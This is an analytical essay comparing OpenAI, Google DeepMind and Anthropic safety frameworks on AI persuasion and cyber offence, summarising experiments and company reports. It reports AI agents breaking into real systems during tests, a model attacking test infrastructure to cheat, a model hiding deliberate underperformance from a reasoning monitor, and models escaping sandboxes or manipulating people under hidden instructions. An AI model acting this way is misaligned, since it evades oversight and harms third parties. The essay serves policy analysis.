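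An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, and pointed out that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. He also considered persuasion harder to define than help with a weapon or a cyber attack, and more open to both good and bad uses. That seems right, since the same skill can spread a conspiracy theory or talk someone out of one, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent have few good uses.

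The most detailed criticism comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He considered persuasion one of the best features of the first framework, because other companies' frameworks lacked it, and he objects that OpenAI did not even make it a Research Category in the new one. He accepts that society and other teams at OpenAI can handle the risks at the old Medium level. But he doesn't believe society could cope with a model at the old Critical level, which could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. He also thinks OpenAI shouldn't hand over responsibility at the High level.

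Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for the exclusion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He grants that the requirement makes some sense, because a company can worry less about harms that people can fix afterwards. But he objects that people have to want to undo the harm, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them not to. It might even convince its users, or other AI systems, that it wasn't especially persuasive. He thinks OpenAI is considering only "mundane and reversible" kinds of persuasion, and he doesn't expect the threat to stay that way.

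This argument is strongest for the most extreme capabilities, where the model could also win over the officials and engineers whose job is to stop it. At lower levels, many people, including political opponents, journalists and judges, would remain unpersuaded and could push back. Mowshowitz thinks the problem starts well below Critical, but he doesn't show where. Even so, the argument exposes a weakness in the requirement, because whether people can remedy a harm depends partly on whether they still see it as a harm.

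OpenAI barely argues for dropping persuasion in its paragraph on the subject, so its best reply has to come from the rest of its framework. The company reserves the framework for the worst risks and says that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. It also reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant. One can reasonably argue from this that a model that writes as well as an average columnist makes many small abuses easier, but that OpenAI can find and stop those account by account after release, so blocking the whole model would be clumsy. If models become much more persuasive than that, OpenAI can put the category back.

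The defence works well for the old Medium level but less well above it. To restore persuasion in time, OpenAI would have to notice a change in the risk, and version 2 doesn't commit it to any regular test that would reveal one, though its voluntary research or its investigations of misuse after release might. OpenAI also doesn't explain why it stopped believing what it wrote in 2023, when it described the top of the scale as a weapon for controlling states. The hardest part of the decision to defend is that OpenAI didn't even make persuasion a Research Category, which would have required little of the company because that status carries such light commitments.

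### What each company publishes when it releases a model

Google publishes the most on manipulation. The November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro report quotes the manipulation threshold, sets out the threat model and describes two kinds of test. One measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and the other measures how well it changes real people's beliefs and behaviour. Google relies mainly on the second because its threshold is about misuse. The report also covers work by outside testers. It concludes that the model had not reached the threshold or the lower alert threshold, which is meant to give early warning.

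Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives about fifteen pages to harmful manipulation, more than to either CBRN weapons or cyber attack. Those pages cover threat models, the assessment against the threshold and independent testing. The part on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyber attack and CBRN weapons but none on manipulation.

Google's framework doesn't promise these public reports. Its disclosure section says only that Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and that it may consider telling other organisations.

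By contrast, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to publishing test results for major releases only in the Tracked Categories, which don't include persuasion. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before release. OpenAI can still choose to publish such results, and version 2 links to work of this kind that appeared separately from any model release, including a report on misuse that OpenAI had disrupted and a study of emotional use of ChatGPT. A compliance document that OpenAI published in 2026 has an entry for harmful manipulation, but it is separate from the Preparedness Framework.

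Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover four areas, none of which includes persuasion, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, decides for itself whether to publish anything about persuasion when it releases a model.

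## What experiments can measure about persuasion and manipulation

To hold a model back for being too persuasive, a developer needs a test it can run before release. OpenAI had several in 2024 and early 2025. Google DeepMind has since built a much larger one for manipulation, and other researchers have run even larger experiments. These studies show that a conversation with a model can change what people think and sometimes what they do. The damage this could cause is much harder to estimate.

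### OpenAI's early tests

In 2024 OpenAI described a persuasion test in the system card for its o1 model, the safety report published with the release. The test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI estimated how often a model's reply would seem more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. The estimates were roughly 80 to 90% for o1, two of its variants and the older GPT-4o. OpenAI treated these figures as percentiles among humans and counted only scores above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman.

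OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) rated the model Medium for persuasion. Some of the tests were games between AI systems. In one, MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 had to trick another model into saying a secret codeword. Schmalbach, a software developer who blogged about the card, reports a 72% success rate, the highest of any model tested. According to the press report *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*, OpenAI said at the time that it was revising its methods for testing real-world persuasion risks, such as spreading misinformation at scale. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category less than two months later.

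These tests were weak evidence about severe harm. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) object in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that OpenAI's rating of o1 relied mainly on how persuasive a message seemed to raters, which rarely matches how much it changes people's minds. The rating could therefore be too high or too low. A percentile also hides the size of the effect. Most forum comments probably persuade nobody, so a model could beat nine in ten of them and still persuade very few people. Getting a chatbot to let slip a codeword is also weak evidence that a model could manipulate a voter or a bank customer.

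### Google's study of 10,101 people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on real people. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, investment and health supplements in each of three countries, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

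- **No AI:** participants turned over cards whose arguments favoured one side.
- **Non-explicit steering:** participants chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive them.
- **Explicit steering:** Gemini had the same kind of hidden goal, plus instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and faced two choices about acting on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition, then donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser or stake a $1 bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they could ask for advice about a supplement or give up part of their bonus for a trial of it. The amounts varied slightly by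 country, and the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. People who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards were counted if they switched sides. The rest were counted if they strengthened their view by moving at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale. The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

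| Outcome | Topic | No AI | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Hardened their view | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | Policy | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Finance | 17% | 19% | 20% |
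| | Health | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Committed money | Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people switched sides under explicit steering and 175 didn't. Among those who saw the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't. Dividing the first odds (327/175) by the second (153/282) gives a ratio of 3.44. The ratio was 2.10 for policy and 1.42 for health.

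Participants' behaviour changed less than their beliefs. The increase in donations in the policy studies was too small to distinguish from chance, as were both behavioural results in health. Indian participants hardened their views less often than others on policy and health, yet they were more likely to commit to action.

Comparing Gemini with cards makes the topics hard to rank. The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the finance or policy cards, so Gemini had less room to do better on health. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards.

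### More manipulation, but not much more success

Google also measured propensity, meaning how often the model uses manipulative tactics. Another AI model checked Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight such tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

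Gemini used these tactics more than three times as often when told to, but this made it no more successful on policy questions by any of the four measures. The instruction did give it a clear advantage on a few outcomes in other areas, such as strengthening participants' existing views about investments and getting them to switch sides on health. Participants were less likely to come to agree with Gemini in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used appeals to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

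The propensity figures depend on how well the AI judge recognises manipulation. It agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of a harder set. Experts and ordinary readers did not agree on the hard cases either. Akbulut and colleagues also count misrepresenting information as manipulation, but none of the eight tactics covers a plain factual falsehood, so a model that persuaded people with many wrong statistics could get a low propensity score.

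Testing with simulated people would be cheaper, but it gave different results from testing with real people. When AI models played the participants, the judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering.

Google's work shows that a developer can run a careful human experiment on a frontier model, but it is less clear what result should worry anyone. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause serious harm, so they used small sums of money and fictitious products. They call their outcome measure "persuasive" efficacy because they can't tell whether a participant yielded to manipulation or to a good argument. King says Google plans to test audio, video and AI agents, and is exploring how to study deeply held personal beliefs ethically.

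### How far a conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several universities. Nineteen models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point agreement scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

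Models were more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's Reddit test compared single replies, so it could not measure this difference.

Training done after a model's main training run also affected how persuasive it was, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a single test before release. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also paired a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, enough to match or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than a point.

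Models now persuade people better than skilled humans do, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The models beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the model write at human speed and length.

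This result is clearly above Medium on OpenAI's old scale. It doesn't show that a model has reached High, because winning individual arguments falls short of changing a whole country.

### What lasts, and what people do

Part of the effect lasts for weeks. In the 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the effect remained weeks later in separate election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants in those experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ in a real campaign.

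Most of the persuasive effect fades over a longer period. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the expert study five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to a model. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But across 15 combinations of model and instructions, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their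 attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign.

Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among those who did. A developer that tested only opinions could therefore miss a model that was very good at getting sympathisers to act. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, so the result may not hold for actions that take more.

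Effects on donations were also strong at first and then faded. In the expert study, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

### The trade-off with accuracy

The models changed opinions mainly by making many factual claims. Many of those claims were wrong, so this was not clearly the rational persuasion that Google's threshold excludes. In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of claims as accurate overall. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, it became more persuasive, but 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

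False claims don't seem to be what makes a model persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more convincing than when they asked it for real facts. More likely, a model that makes as many claims as it can gets more of them wrong. Listeners don't provide much of a check on false claims, since in the expert study the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt it had lied to them.

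This makes the distinction between persuasion and manipulation hard to apply. A model could leave millions of people with wrong beliefs and the feeling of being well informed, without using guilt, fear or false urgency.

### From a 13-point shift to a count of votes

Chen and colleagues provide enough figures to estimate how a shift in opinion could affect an election. In their first experiment, a video or a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper, in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained roughly a month later. They also bought adverts on Meta that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 wrote at least two messages. If 130 million American adults saw the advert, the same rate would produce about 1.1 million conversations, and changing the minds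 of 5% of those people would yield about 57,000 votes.

That total rests on at least five assumptions. The table below changes one at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Value behind the 57,000 | Alternative | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 130 million see an advert, and fewer than 1% chat | All 130 million have the conversation, in a chatbot they already use | 6.5 million |
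| Persistence | 5 points remain | 1.9 points remain, if the shift fades as it did in the expert study | 22,000 |
| Behaviour | Every changed opinion becomes a vote | One in ten does (invented figure) | 5,700 |
| Counter-persuasion | No opponent responds | Opponents win back half (invented figure) | 29,000 |
| Realism | The effect is as large as in a paid survey | It is 14% as large | 8,000 |

The 14% is the median estimate from a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals. They were estimating how much of a video advert's effect in an experiment would carry over to real life, so the figure is only a rough guide to chatbots.

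The campaign wins about 150 votes if all four of the lower values hold, and 6.5 million if only the reach changes. The measured shift of 13 points is the same in both cases, so even a perfect measurement of persuasiveness would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Ben Tappin makes a similar argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025).

An outside campaign has to pay for every conversation, and Chen and colleagues think this keeps the present danger small. I would watch this assumption about reach most closely, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. Whoever controls what a popular chatbot argues for could reach its users without adverts.

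Chen and colleagues also estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote, against $100 for video adverts. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that adverts keep only 1% of their experimental effect, the lowest estimate from any expert, while chatbots keep all of theirs. With the median estimate of 14%, a vote won by video would cost about $7. The researchers acknowledge that they may be overstating how well chatbots would do.

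Even 6.5 million votes would not lead to severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, unless they put someone in office who then caused harm on that scale. A bank run could cause such harm more directly, but none of these experiments tested anything like that, and it is hard to see how one could do so ethically.

### What a developer could learn before release

Developers can practically measure short-term changes in opinion within a release schedule. The first petition experiment collected answers from 8,000 people in six days. A developer could compare a new model with the last one, with cards or with human experts, and treat a sudden jump as a warning.

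Measuring whether persuasion lasts takes months, by which time a company may have replaced the model. The effect of repeated conversations is even harder to measure. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one or a few conversations with a stranger, while many people talk to the same chatbot every day. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues studied partisan media in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) and concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect the cumulative effect of repeated exposure. The same problem probably applies to chatbots, where a small daily effect might add up or wear off.

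Whether persuasion counts as measurable depends on what the test is supposed to show. Existing tests don't track the potential for severe harm closely enough to meet OpenAI's criterion. Google's experiments can show whether a model changes beliefs and behaviour, but Google still has to judge whether severe harm could result.

Some of the missing evidence, especially on reach and repetition, will come only from watching how people use a model after release. That is a reasonable argument for the monitoring OpenAI prefers, but a persuasive model could change many people's minds before anyone noticed.

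## Why cyber offence has thresholds in two frameworks and none in Anthropic's scaling policy

Cyber offence is much easier to test than persuasion. A tester can tell a model to break into some software and find out within hours or days whether it succeeded. Even so, of the three companies, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for it. In September 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it judges to have reached its higher threshold. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, although for more than a year the company kept cyber attack on a list of capabilities that might need one.

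### OpenAI's two thresholds

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the software's maker didn't intend, such as take control of the computer it runs on. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

OpenAI's High threshold is mostly about the number of attacks. Criminals already know how to break into companies, but much of the work requires skilled people, who are scarce. A model reaches High if it removes such bottlenecks, either by running a whole operation by itself against a reasonably well-defended target or by automating both the search for useful vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits for them. A gang with enough staff to attack five hospitals a month might then attack hundreds. OpenAI worries that this could upset the present balance between attackers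 and defenders.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can create new attacks in either of two ways. It can, without human involvement, find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. Or, given only a broad goal, it can invent a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI thinks one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

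The entry for High also describes a danger from the model itself. A model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get past the monitoring and the sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) that OpenAI uses to control it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk on its list. Cyber offence is unusual among the Tracked Categories because it threatens the tests and safeguards for the rest.

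In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cyber. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the catastrophes that OpenAI now plans for: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". Multibillion-dollar losses could be far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI may be planning for somewhat smaller disasters than its framework requires.

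### Google's one threshold, and how it changed

Google has a single CCL for cyber attack, called "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, the same measure of harm that Google uses for manipulation. A chatbot that coached thousands of criminals with limited skills could qualify, and so could an agent that carried out attacks by itself.

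Google's earlier thresholds were more specific. Version 1.0, in May 2024, had one for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations and another for a model that could let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure. In version 2.0, Google changed the second to a model that could help cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In version 3.0, it dropped the automation threshold and replaced the factor of ten with the present wording about severe harm.

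The new wording is closer to what Google wants to prevent, since a tenfold saving on an attack that does little damage isn't a severe risk. It is also harder for outsiders to check. A laboratory could try to measure how much cheaper a model makes an attack, but expected harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well defenders would respond, both of which Google has to estimate.

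Google recommends Security Level 2+ for cyber, as it does for manipulation. It acknowledges that governments with large hacking operations might want to steal such a model, but expects automated defence and society's ability to adapt to limit the damage from a theft. It therefore thinks still higher security is probably unjustified. Google has no lower tier for cyber harm that is significant but not severe, which would probably include most ransomware attacks (locking a victim's files and demanding payment).

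Google's threshold is also narrower than OpenAI's in one way, because Google treats cyber attack purely as misuse. It requires a safety case only for external release, since it judges that its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal well enough with misuse by its own staff. A model that attacked something without being asked to would fall under Google's separate domain for misalignment.

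The distinction became important with the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026. OpenAI says the agents responsible were taking a cyber skills test at the time. Nobody had told them to attack another company, so a threshold for misuse would not have covered what they did.

Google's models have come close to its cyber threshold. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift, but not the critical capability level (CCL) itself.

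### Anthropic's unfinished assessment

Anthropic once had a cyber boundary too. According to *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, the Claude 3 model card reported separate tests for cyber, biology and autonomous replication. For each, Anthropic set a boundary for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two sets of protections it had defined in detail.

By version 2.0 of the scaling policy, in October 2024, cyber had moved to the list of capabilities under study, where it stayed through version 2.2. Anthropic defined "Cyber Operations" as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, and its examples included chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware and large intrusions that are hard to detect. That definition is fairly close to OpenAI's thresholds, since a model that automated such attacks would probably have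 reached High, and perhaps Critical.

Anthropic promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and record any notable results. It hoped to publish an update about every six months. It also said it would consider giving different users different levels of access, or releasing models in phases.

Anthropic was unsure where to set a threshold, and it also thought that stricter protection might prove unnecessary by the time models had the capability, for example because defenders could use the same skills. In the same document, it justified its weapons thresholds on the opposite ground, that it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". A company can use a model to find and repair holes in its own software before anyone attacks, but a model's help in making a pathogen does not give anyone immunity to it.

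Google makes a similar argument about cyber defence, but only to justify a moderate level of security for a risk it already tracks. Google and Anthropic divided in a similar way over manipulation.

Anthropic said its assessment was meant to work out what threshold and safeguards a future version of the policy should have. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, included neither, and the table in version 3.4 still has no row for cyber. The main text doesn't explain why cyber isn't among the risks the company prioritises most. GovAI's complaint that version 3.0 removed risks without explanation seems justified here. Anthropic does have tiers for cyber offence in a separate document, which it wrote to comply with California law.

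Anthropic may have set no cyber threshold because it generally prioritises threats with a worse record of past damage. Cyber attacks are common, but even the worst have fallen well short of a global catastrophe. NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and is among the costliest attacks on record, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. COVID-19, Anthropic's yardstick for new biological weapons, did far more.

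This explanation weakened during 2026. Anthropic gives past damage less weight where AI seems likely to change the pattern, and a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems by itself looks like such a case. Anthropic could reply that the same models will help to repair those flaws, and they may, but attackers need only one unrepaired flaw, and hospitals and power companies often take months to install updates.

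Leaving cyber out of the table also affects what Anthropic must publish. If it uses a new model only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those it has already analysed. Hacking ability alone doesn't trigger this requirement, though it could do so indirectly by making a misaligned model more dangerous.

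### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. More testing led to the confirmed rating of 1 September.

The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model rated High. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two tests.

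| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (262 tasks, up to four tries each) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking through software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems (22 targets) | 1 | 10 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 34 | 86 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once (10 scenarios) | 6 | 9 |

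Astra also scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI thinks memorisation may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one it had memorised in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

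The Critical threshold concerns real, well-defended systems, so none of these scores corresponds directly to it. The closest evidence comes from a test in which OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. Breaking into the official release took another 12 hours. The operating system took less than 12 hours.

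Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as its predecessor, and some of its successes involved zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The threshold requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is debatable whether two successes in OpenAI's laboratory and none in Irregular's tests against fully hardened targets count as "many", although OpenAI could also rely on the other way of reaching Critical, a new strategy carried out from start to finish. The company seems to have chosen the cautious reading, with good reason, since it treats all such tests as a lower bound and an attacker could spend much longer than 41 hours on a valuable target.

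The system card also describes a test in which OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra trying to underperform in secret. A model that hides its abilities looks weaker than it is, so this finding doesn't cast doubt on the Critical rating, but it could make it harder for a company to decide later that a model is still below a threshold.

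### What OpenAI stopped, and what it didn't

OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the parts of its work on Astra that failed to meet its new controls and continued with the rest.

The Hugging Face breach led to some of the biggest pauses. Right after it, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the breach and the early findings on Astra, but the later account of 1 September links the two-week pause to the breach.

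OpenAI responded to the August finding about Astra with further restrictions. It isolated the model more tightly, encrypted its weights, and began monitoring every use that involved tools. By 18 August some training and testing met the new standard, but many other tasks remained on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Its largest planned training run, which had also been on hold, resumed on 28 August.

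Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. The slowdown was expensive but short. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Astra went on general release as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement and two days after OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

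Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the confirmed rating on 1 September, the new safeguards already existed and there was nothing left to halt. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical, the record looks worse, because the company was apparently still working out some of its new security requirements while smaller-scale work on Astra continued. The halt clause doesn't make clear which date applies. Anthropic's version 2.2 avoided this ambiguity for its own thresholds by committing the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

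Read literally, the word "specified" also lets OpenAI resume development once it has decided which safeguards it needs, even if it hasn't finished building them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI sets a stricter requirement that a model at Critical have adequate safeguards during development. The partial pause fits the stricter requirement reasonably well, since OpenAI says it let Astra work continue only where the new controls were in place.

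Outsiders have no good way to judge whether those controls were enough. Version 2 describes safeguards for the High standard in an appendix but leaves the Critical standard for later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on version 2, calls even the High standard "super vague" and objects that nobody can tell how much assurance would suffice. For Astra, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards and the company's leadership decided they were sufficient for release, but the public has only a summary.

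According to the summary, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies looked for ways round the complete set of safeguards and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found some new ways round them, which it says it has dealt with.

OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach. It gives a model a nearly impossible hacking task and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't prove that the model will behave well in other settings.

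### Similar restrictions at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI restricts access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The standard version refuses most requests to write an exploit, even one intended only to show that a flaw is real. Approved security workers can apply for a less restricted service called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI first opened to a small group of testers.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of the demonstration exploits with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Even for approved users, it fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. OpenAI sets tighter limits on accounts it considers high-risk. It has since released GPT-6 Cyber, a separate product for security work, listed on its *Safety* news page under 5 November.

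Anthropic has a very similar arrangement without a cyber threshold. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes in its announcement as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. When cyber was still on its list for study, Anthropic said it would consider this kind of tiered access, which was supposed to come with a threshold.

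Anthropic and OpenAI have also acted together. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, and to limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, dated 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

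OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't fit this case well because they describe a model that breaks into systems. A weakness in an encryption method is mathematical, and it may affect thousands of systems without breaking into any of them. A model that found one might not reach the Critical threshold until it or someone else turned the discovery into an attack. Both companies restricted the findings anyway, although only one of them has a cyber threshold.

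### Whether Anthropic needs a cyber threshold

The main argument for a threshold is that outsiders can hold a company to it. OpenAI wrote down its definition of Critical cyber capability, and what it would do about it, more than a year before Astra reached that level. Anyone can now compare that promise with the company's behaviour and ask why some development continued. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, so outsiders could not accuse it of crossing one even if it gave the whole public unrestricted access to Mythos. Anthropic does promise to follow the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy changes, so outsiders can check its behaviour against any report that covers its cyber protections. But they would usually learn of a change only afterwards, in the next report.

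Delaying a flagship model for several weeks is very expensive. A written threshold also makes it easier for people inside the company to argue for a delay, because the company has already committed to one. No public evidence shows whether this affected the argument inside OpenAI in August, but Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown.

Anthropic could answer that a company without a threshold can respond faster and more flexibly. It doesn't have to wait until a model meets a definition written in an earlier year, or argue about whether two systems count as "many". It can restrict one dangerous skill, as with cryptography, without deciding where that skill fits on a scale. Definitions and tests become outdated quickly. OpenAI has already retired the tests it used to identify High cyber capability, because its models now do too well on them for the scores to be very informative.

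The Hugging Face breach gives this answer some support. OpenAI had two cyber thresholds, yet it monitored only its largest training runs and internal use of its frontier models, not every training run or test that involved tools. It believes the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the breach, but the internal test that led to it ran without them. Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold, then searched its records and found that its models had also broken into real systems during testing, Axios reports. On this evidence, a cyber threshold made little difference to whether a company's models stayed within their test environments.

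But a company with a threshold can still act early, because the threshold only sets the least it must do. OpenAI's framework allowed it to pause its riskiest research runs straight after the breach, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. The argument about speed is therefore a good reason to allow judgement in addition to a threshold, but a poor reason to have no threshold.

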